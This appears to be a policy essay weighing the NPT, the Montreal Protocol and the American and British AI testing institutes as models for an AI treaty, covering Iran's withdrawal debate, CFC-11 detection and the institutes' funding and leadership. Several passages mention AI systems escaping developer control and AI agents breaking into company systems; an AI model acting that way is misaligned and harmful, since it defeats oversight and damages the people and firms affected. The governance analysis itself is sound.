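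The strikes of 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also made inspectors lose track of the most dangerous material. Some people would want to attack secret data centres as a last resort for enforcing an AI treaty. Such an attack could similarly destroy the site everyone knew about and leave nobody able to find the next one.

### The debate in Tehran about leaving

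Iranian politicians have been threatening to leave the treaty for years. According to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, a hardline member of parliament complained in September 2025 that the speaker had blocked a debate on withdrawal, and other members had said that the Supreme National Security Council would have to decide first. In March 2026 the spokesman for parliament's national security commission said that membership had brought Iran no benefit.

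More proposals to withdraw came in the autumn. On 20 September a member of parliament submitted an urgent bill to withdraw, arguing that after two attacks the treaty brought Iran nothing but harm. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the national security commission, replied that Iran would not leave, on instructions from more senior officials. He added that he thought it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon.

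By 13 November Iranian MPs were debating a change in nuclear doctrine as well as withdrawal from the treaty. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) also said that the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack less likely for the moment. On 23 November the commission's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said that several bills were registered and that parliament would act quickly once the country's leaders agreed. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti, which reported his remarks, added that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had earlier raised the possibility of leaving if the fighting resumed.

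Parliament doesn't control the decision, so the number of bills is poor evidence of what Iran will do. Mohsen Rezaei's condition is more informative, because it makes withdrawal depend on a further shock. Analysts told the German broadcaster DW that threatening to quit may give Iran more leverage than quitting would, which would explain why Iran keeps repeating the threat without giving formal notice.

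Ardestani argues that a government that wants a forbidden weapon does best to stay in the treaty until it has one. This is the most worrying argument for anyone who relies on a withdrawal clause for warning, because counting withdrawals would not distinguish that government from other members for most of that time.

### A third failed review conference

The NPT's members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iran's inspected facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus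 and did not put the text forward.

The two previous conferences also failed, in 2015 over the Middle East zone and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 the five recognised nuclear powers disagreed on many issues, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. An early draft mentioned a successor to New START, but the final version did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

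A failed conference doesn't change any member's legal obligations. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement on a final document, and the treaty stayed in force. But three failures in a row are new, and *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that members still praise the treaty but do little to follow through.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others would keep their promises if they ignored their own. The warning is fair, but most members also have a reason to stay in the treaty whether or not the United States and Russia disarm: they don't want their neighbours to have the bomb. That reason would weaken quickly if one of those neighbours got a bomb anyway. The next review conference is in 2031, and the status of Iran's uranium could change considerably before then.

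### Did the treaty cause restraint?

The treaty's long life would be weak evidence that it restrains its members if they had never wanted nuclear weapons, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about undemanding treaties would suggest.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the treaty's effect is hard to establish. Some countries joined because they had no interest in the bomb and wanted civilian technology. Others wanted a bomb, gave in to pressure to join, and then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. In still others, a government with nuclear ambitions inherited its predecessor's membership and could not leave without revealing its plans. All of them have a motive to say they never wanted nuclear weapons, so an outsider cannot reliably tell them apart.

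Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best-known attempt to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then paired members with non-members that looked very similar and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

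Matching can only correct for factors that researchers can observe, and governments that want nuclear weapons hide the evidence. CSIS also points out that there are few cases, their dates are uncertain, and reclassifying a handful can change a result. Of 13 earlier studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. But Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests suggest that an unobserved factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

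The treaty probably did cause some restraint, but less than the sixfold difference suggests. Its effect was presumably largest on governments that were tempted but undecided. Governments with no interest in a bomb had nothing to give up, and North Korea wanted one enough to leave the treaty despite the consequences. Almost every government that could build frontier AI already wants it, so the record of countries that never wanted a bomb is a poor guide to how these governments would behave.

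### Security guarantees and export controls

American pressure also kept some countries from building bombs. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It ratified the NPT in 1975 under American and Canadian pressure, and dropped plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States warned that the alliance was at stake. Taiwan had already ratified the treaty when it pursued a weapons programme, and the United States forced it to stop in the 1970s and again in 1988. In both cases, dependence on American protection seems to have mattered more than the treaty.

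A security guarantee works only while people believe it. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994, after the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. They did not promise to defend it, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Any country that considers giving up weapons in return for such promises will now have this case in mind.

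Export controls made the technology harder to get. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common rules for what they would sell. The rules slowed weapons programmes but did not reliably stop them. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

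These causes are hard to separate from the treaty. The NPT requires members to attach inspections to their nuclear exports, and it gave the United States a standard to hold its allies to. But the overlap is also a weakness, because the United States protects many of the countries most able to build a bomb, leads much of the work on export controls, and pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. If it lost interest in non-proliferation, all three supports would weaken at once, in a common-cause failure.

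### How many defections an AI regime could tolerate

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than people feared in 1961. Only one country has left the NPT since 1995, in more than 5,000 country-years of membership, which is an extraordinary record for an international agreement. Yet the countries that stayed out, left or cheated account for much of the world's nuclear danger, and compliance by 180 others does little to offset it.

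The world has been able to tolerate these failures so far because threats of retaliation have deterred countries that have nuclear weapons from using them, and because a new nuclear power starts with only a few warheads. An AI regime could also tolerate some defections if the main danger were that a defector would gain a military advantage, since its rivals would have time to respond. If the danger is that a sufficiently capable system escapes its developer's control, the first defection could cause a catastrophe, so the regime could not tolerate any defections among those able to build such a system.

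Preventing every violation is very hard. Suppose that ten countries could build a forbidden system and that each independently had a 1% chance per year of starting to do so, a little below Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate for NPT members. The chance that none of them started within twenty years would be only about 13%. For that chance to reach 90%, each country's rate would have to be about 0.05% a year. The NPT's exit rate since 1995 is lower than that, but nearly all the country-years it covers are from countries that weren't trying to build a bomb.

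Inspectors might catch a defector after it starts a weapons programme but before it finishes. Fourteen years passed between the discovery of North Korea's undeclared plutonium and the country's first nuclear test. Enriching uranium takes large plants and a lot of time, and a country has to repeat the work for each new bomb. But a trained AI model can be copied in hours, so a single defector that published the model's files, or lost control of them, could supply everyone else.

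## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest case of an international agreement that lasted and worked. It limits its members' production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every country has joined, and none has left. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the small UN office that supports the treaty, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

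The protocol's age alone is weak evidence that it is durable. A treaty with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 47% chance of lasting 37 years, and people choose this one as an example because it succeeded. Its history is more informative, because members made the limits far stricter without any of them leaving and dealt with a serious violation.

### Tightening the limits without new ratifications

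The original treaty was modest. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs and then halve it by the late 1990s, while developing countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members agreed to phase out these CFCs, with a 2000 deadline for developed countries. In 1992 they moved that deadline up to 1996.

They could move this fast because the treaty separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the timetable for a chemical already on the list. Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. Six months after formal notice, the decision binds every member, including those that opposed it, and no parliament has to ratify it. An amendment, which can add a new chemical, binds only the countries that ratify it. As of July 2026 members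 had never held a vote on anything, so they had never used the majority rule, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

An AI treaty would need something similar, since any fixed definition of a dangerous model would soon be out of date. But governments would be giving up their veto over future limits, which is much easier to accept for refrigerants than for a technology with military uses. A government that disliked an adjustment could also leave, as the Montreal Protocol allows with only a year's notice.

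Expert panels tell members when to adjust the controls. At least every four years, they review the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of substitutes. Many of the technical experts work in the industries concerned. That creates some risk of regulatory capture, but it also means that people who have tried the substitutes tell members which ones are ready.

### Why producers and poorer countries joined

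The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, opposed limits until 1986 and then supported international ones. It had a good chance of selling the substitutes, and a purely American ban would have left it competing with foreign companies that still sold CFCs. Once the treaty was in force, companies that had invested in substitutes had a reason to defend it.

Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Each new member therefore left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Members can also cut off trade with one of their own. They did so for the first time in November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's right to trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses but also damage ozone.

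Trade limits alone might have looked like rich countries punishing poor ones for a problem the rich had mostly caused. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years.

Money also helped keep the treaty working after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. Donors paid to close its CFC factories, and production ended in 2000, four years late.

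Several whaling countries left the International Whaling Commission over its moratorium, but unlike the chemical companies, they had no substitute to sell. This partly supports the objection that durable treaties require little of their members, because the legal limits on ozone-depleting chemicals tightened about as fast as the cost of complying fell.

### The CFC-11 violation

CFC-11 is a gas once widely used to make insulating foam. The protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that somebody was probably still making it.

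Without new production, the amount of CFC-11 in the air should fall steadily as old foam leaks less and sunlight breaks the gas down. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air with more CFC-11 also began to contain more of the industrial gases typical of eastern Asia.

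Montzka and colleagues estimated the increase at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in atmospheric circulation might explain up to half of it. But their simulations reproduced the widening gap between the hemispheres only when emissions rose. To explain the increase, old foam would have had to leak twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier.

That summer the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas. In May 2019 Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to locate the emissions more precisely. At least 40 to 60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Nobody has firmly located the source of the remaining increase.

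| | Global CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (tonnes a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the increase | 54,000 (2002–2012) | 7,200 (2008–2012) |
| During it | 67,000 (2014–2016) | About 15,000 (2014–2017) |
| Afterwards | 52,000 (2019) | 5,000 (2019) |

The extra emissions began in about 2013, so the violation lasted roughly five years before scientists reported it and another year before emissions returned to normal. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* attributes the drop to a crackdown by the Chinese government, prompted by the studies and investigations. The crackdown probably explains most of the drop, but traces of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China began to fall in 2017 or 2018, so some factories may have stopped before the first paper appeared.

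Montzka said the treaty appeared to have passed a major test, according to CIRES, the Colorado research institute where some of his co-authors worked. The correction was impressive, particularly since nobody had to threaten China with sanctions in public. Detection was less impressive, because the treaty's own reporting system relied on governments' figures and showed nothing wrong. Members learned of the violation from scientists measuring the air. Foam made in those years may also hold up to 112,000 tonnes of the gas, more than two years' worth of global emissions, and will leak it over decades. Even so, scientists think the world has avoided any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

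Members have been slow to improve the monitoring. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, they again discussed adding stations in regions that have few, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, also still do not match what governments report. Members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

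### Ozone recovery and the Kigali Amendment

In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to their policies. The protocol would be nearly 80 years old by the time its original goal was met.

By then most of its work may concern the climate. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs and HCFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15% a year. That October, after seven years of negotiation, members agreed to the Kigali Amendment. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85% in the 2040s. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their initial targets and that world HFC production peaked in 2023.

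allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026. That is a good result for most treaties, but 22 parties had still not ratified it ten years after it was agreed. The amendment also took more than two years to come into force. If an AI treaty needed an amendment to cover each new kind of dangerous system, the rules might take effect several generations of models too late.

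### The United States as a member and a funder

The United States remains a party to both the protocol and the Kigali Amendment (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, *10 Years After Kigali*, 2026), even though it is leaving many other international bodies. Its delegates attended the July 2026 talks in Bangkok, where they complained that the expert panel's funding estimates were too high.

Industry support is the most likely reason the United States has stayed in the Montreal Protocol. In 2020, during President Trump's first term, Congress passed a law requiring cuts in HFCs, with strong backing from the US Chamber of Commerce. Schonhardt (2025), in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, judged an American exit unlikely because it could hurt American businesses that sell equipment to countries switching away from HFCs.

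American money is less secure. The United States has provided about a quarter of the Multilateral Fund's income since 1991. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cancel $437 million for international organisations, including the money for the protocol, and Congress agreed that July. It is unclear whether the United States has paid into the Fund in 2026. Schonhardt also describes proposed cuts to NOAA and NASA, which help monitor the atmosphere. A hostile American government could therefore stay in the treaty while weakening both the Fund and the monitoring that helps catch violations.

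The Fund is already shrinking. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from almost $1 billion for the previous three years. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier contributions. The expert panel had estimated that the Fund needed $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to an earlier allAfrica report, so the agreed sum covers 41% to 57% of that.

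The shortfall may be smaller than it looks. Australia and the United States argued that the last round had provided far more than developing countries needed, and the large carryover gives that argument some support. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) called the underspending a missed opportunity. Either way, countries that expected help with the next HFC cuts can rely on less of it.

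The secretariat also has financial problems. Its head warned in July that on current plans its cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031, leaving it unable to service the treaty. At the end of April, members owed its trust fund $5.3 million, nearly a full year's contributions, although about 70% of that was for 2026, which was only a third over. Members responded in November with savings such as a shorter preparatory meeting in 2027.

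### Would the same features work for AI?

Countries could keep refrigeration under the protocol because manufacturers switched to a different gas and slightly modified their machines. The Fund had to cover only the cost of that change. Restricted AI systems would have no such general substitute. A specialised model that designs drugs might provide much of the medical benefit of a more dangerous system, but it would be of little use to a government that wanted a military lead over its rivals. A fund also could not easily compensate countries for the growth and military power they had agreed to forgo.

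Ozone protection was also a bargain for the United States, the largest producer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. American cuts would have been worth over $1 trillion even if no other country had acted. A government in that position has little reason to cheat. By contrast, a government that limited its own AI developers while its rivals carried on would bear the losses and still face much of the danger.

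People who favour restraint can reply that phasing out CFCs looked expensive at first too. One American estimate from 1988 put the cost of halving CFC use within ten years at $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the estimate had fallen to $2.45, even though the goal was now to eliminate CFCs by 1996. The prospect of a ban had given companies a reason to look for alternatives, and they found them sooner than expected. Forecasts of the cost of limiting AI could be too high for the same reason, especially when they come from the companies that the limits would restrict.

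This is a fair warning against trusting early estimates, but the difficulty of complying may change in opposite directions for CFCs and AI. Avoiding CFCs became easier each year as engineers improved the substitutes and old equipment wore out. Avoiding a forbidden AI system would probably become harder, because better chips and algorithms would make it cheaper to build and more useful to own. Members might sign a limit that required little sacrifice and find twenty years later that it required a great deal.

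The trade rules may be easier to copy. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and a treaty could deny those chips to countries that stayed out. That would put strong pressure on countries that must import them, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips.

Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect. CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the world, so a station in Hawaii could register gas from factories that no international inspector had visited. A training run leaves no comparable trace, and inspectors can't tell what a data centre's computers are working on from its electricity use and heat. Scientists took about five years to expose the CFC-11 violation even with gas in the air to measure. The ozone layer could withstand that delay because the damage built up slowly, but an AI developer could train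 a forbidden system and lose control of it in the same period.

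## The American and British AI safety institutes

A government that wants to know what an AI model can do has to obtain the model and test it, because it can't detect a model's abilities from a distance as it can a banned gas. Britain and the United States each set up a body to do this testing in November 2023. Both bodies have since been through a change of government, so they offer some of the first evidence of how AI institutions respond to a shock, though the evidence covers only three years.

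### How the two bodies began

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created a taskforce on large AI models. It gave the taskforce £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Several leading developers agreed there to let governments test new models before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Parliament never passed an act to establish the institute.

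President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but doesn't regulate companies.

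Companies therefore had to report to the government, but they did not have to give the new institute their models, so it negotiated for access. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested a model from each company.

The table compares the two bodies as of late 2026.

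| | American centre | British institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name in 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Current name | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | AI Security Institute |
| Legal basis | Executive decision, no founding statute | Ministerial decision, no founding statute |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | Roughly $80 million |
| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Two directors |
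| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Public reports on models | Stopped by August 2026 | Continuing |

### The American centre changes hands

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for compulsory reporting. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up under the department's own authority. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris included nobody from the institute.

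In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that censorship and regulation had too often been justified as national security. The centre would still rely on voluntary agreements and test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also evaluate foreign models and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered a burden on American companies. Lutnick's list of risks left out loss of human control over AI, which is central to the acute risk period.

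The centre continued to test models. In 2025 it found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over systems the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. That September it published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, concluding that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

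By that measure, the centre had more access to models in Trump's second year than it ever had under Biden. The companies had their own reasons to cooperate, since the centre's staff could find faults that the companies had missed, and some could draw on classified knowledge of weapons that no company had. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

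### Vacancies and White House control

The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its access. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

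Meanwhile, control had begun to move towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the formal transfer has taken place.

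On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By mid-October the centre had also changed its name again, to its current one.

The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, which matters more for a safety declaration than any other change. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The tests may well be continuing, and officials may be reading the results, but outsiders can no longer judge whether the work is good or whether anyone acts on it.

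Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. The president could already direct the centre through the commerce secretary, so it had little legal independence to lose. Its main protection was NIST's reputation as a largely apolitical technical body, and staff who answer to the White House will find it harder to rely on that reputation.

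A study like Lewis's would probably still count the centre as surviving, since a new name alone is not a termination. If its leadership moved to the White House, it would be less obvious how to classify the centre.

### The unpublished testing framework

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models' hacking abilities. This came a few weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework provides for tests before a model's release, and the centre has a role in it.

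Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had met its own 1 August deadline for the AI testing framework but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) described this as only a very partial disclosure in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides also reached an agreement about further documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the national cyber director's office later declined to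 produce key ones.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and people might learn how to hack from a detailed test of hacking ability. Those reasons don't apply to a list of the companies taking part, or to a description of what happens when a model fails. Without that information, nobody outside the government can tell whether developers are complying, and outsiders might not notice if a future president quietly dropped the framework.

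Trump added a second voluntary arrangement in September, when he asked leading companies to sign a safety pact and police themselves. As of early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor whether they kept to the pact.

### The bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

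Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed authorising $100 million and removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. An authorisation doesn't provide any money, since Congress has to appropriate it separately. For 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million.

The Senate has a similar bill from the Republican Todd Young, co-sponsored by the Democrat Maria Cantwell. The support from both parties is encouraging, because opponents might otherwise treat the centre as a leftover of the Biden administration. But any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again. Obernolte is also working on a broader draft that would combine the centre's statute with limits on state AI laws. That could help the statute pass by attaching it to something the industry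 wants, or prevent it from passing by tying it to a much more contentious argument.

Judging by the record of other American agencies, a statute would make the centre less likely to be abolished. It would do less to prevent a repeat of the problems of 2026, because the centre would still be part of a department the president controls, and a statute alone would not fill the director's post or stop the White House from withholding reports. Congress could also require the centre to publish its findings, which would probably protect its function better than just making it permanent.

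Young's bill directs the centre to develop voluntary standards but would not give it a right to test anything. In October Cantwell proposed going further. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her proposal for federal safety standards for frontier models, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and independent audits. The proposal has no legislative text yet and its penalties are undecided, but it would give companies a reason to cooperate with testers even when they would rather not.

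### The British institute under three prime ministers

The British institute has had an easier three years. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister two years later, but none of the three prime ministers tried to close the institute.

The British institute's name and emphasis changed in February 2025, shortly after the Paris summit, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, which reproduces the government's announcement, says the new name reflects a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

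The narrower mandate was a loss for people who care about discrimination by AI systems. It probably did not raise the risk of an irreversible catastrophe and may have lowered it, because the institute kept studying whether people could lose control of AI and dropped its work on discrimination, which had made it a target in Washington. A narrower mandate counts as weakening only if it removes work that the safety declaration would rely on.

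The British institute's funding has grown. ABC News puts its annual budget at about eight times the American centre's $10 million. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is roughly two years of its present budget. The institute has also committed more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

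Its leadership has changed several times, though in a more orderly way than the American centre's. Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in early 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. By November the directors were Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who helped build the institute, stepped down as its full-time chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An institute that depends on a few well-known experts could lose much of its ability through such departures, even if no politician intends it.

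The legal position has hardly changed. Labour came to power promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and Kyle said in 2024 that he wanted to make the institute independent of ministers. The institute is still a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said in October 2026 that they might strengthen a cybersecurity bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. That would help essential services prepare for AI incidents, but it wouldn't change the institute's legal status. A minister could still merge, redirect or cut the institute without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

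### What the British institute produces

An institute's publications are better evidence than its budget that it functions. The AI Security Institute recently compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the best closed models. It found that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Any plan to control frontier AI through a few companies has to account for that gap, because it is roughly how long only those companies have a dangerous ability.

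The AI Security Institute has also published, in the journal *Science*, a study of how persuasive conversational AI can be, so outside scientists can examine its methods.

On 29 November the directors wrote to the prime minister. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee, announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement.

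This is close to what a testing body is supposed to do, which is to warn a government and be listened to. But the letter became public because the prime minister asked the institute to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Another prime minister could have kept it private, and nothing in British law would have prevented that. Outsiders in the United States faced that kind of secrecy this year.

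The institute also has to keep the companies' goodwill while politicians increasingly want to regulate them. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China, but that its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow.

### Access depends on consent

Neither body can make a company hand over a model. The British institute says it tests leading systems before their public release, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In his response to the directors' letter, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he could not order them to accept it.

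Relying on companies' consent has worked better than sceptics expected, at least judging by how many have signed agreements. It may also get testers more cooperation than a legal right would. A company that wants their help can provide versions of a model without its usual safeguards, explain how the model works and answer questions, while one that is compelled might do the minimum.

Testing that depends on a company's consent is least reliable when it is most needed. A company has little to lose by admitting testers to a model it already believes is safe. But if it suspected that its newest system was dangerous, or was racing to release it before a rival, it could delay access, shorten the test, or keep the model for internal use and never submit it. A tester that embarrassed a company might also find the next agreement harder to get, so it might withhold criticism without outsiders knowing.

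Britain also needs another government's goodwill, since most frontier developers are American. The Cabinet Office said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", but didn't explain what that work involved. If it included getting the US government's permission, an American president could cut off the British institute's access as well as the American centre's, and the two would not be the independent safeguards they appear to be.

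### Have the institutes survived?

There is a reasonable case for optimism about both institutes. Trump opposed Biden's AI policy and revoked its central order, yet the American testing body kept its funding, signed agreements with more companies and gained a role in testing models before release. It was still producing work in October 2026, when the data company Scale published a chemical-risk benchmark in partnership with it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The British institute has grown under both main parties. Governments may want to know what AI can do whatever their politics, which would explain why these bodies survived a hostile turn that many people expected to destroy them.

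A pessimist would reply that the American centre still runs tests, but that they are now much less useful to anyone outside the government. It has stopped issuing reports, it has no permanent head, and its staff answer at least informally to the White House. Its $10 million in funding is no more than Congress set aside for it in 2024, although models have become far more capable. Both bodies have narrower mandates than in 2023, and the one legal duty the American government had imposed on frontier developers is gone.

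The pessimist is closer to the truth about the United States. The institution survived, which answers the first of the four questions. It kept its access to models, and may have expanded it, but lost leadership and independence. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers comply with the new framework. No replacement has taken over the centre's public reporting, although the British institute covers some of the same topics.

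The optimist has the stronger argument about Britain, though no British government has yet wanted to close the institute. Sunak founded it, and his two successors had their own reasons to keep it. A minister determined to please AI companies, or short of money in a recession, would be a much harder test of whether it can last.

Even if both institutes were thriving, their survival alone would be weak evidence that they will last. If each had a 10% chance of closing in any given year, both would still survive three years about half the time.

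### The international network

The two countries also tried to build an international network. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a group of governments agreed to link their testing bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump's election, with the United States as chair. China was not among the ten founding members, which were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

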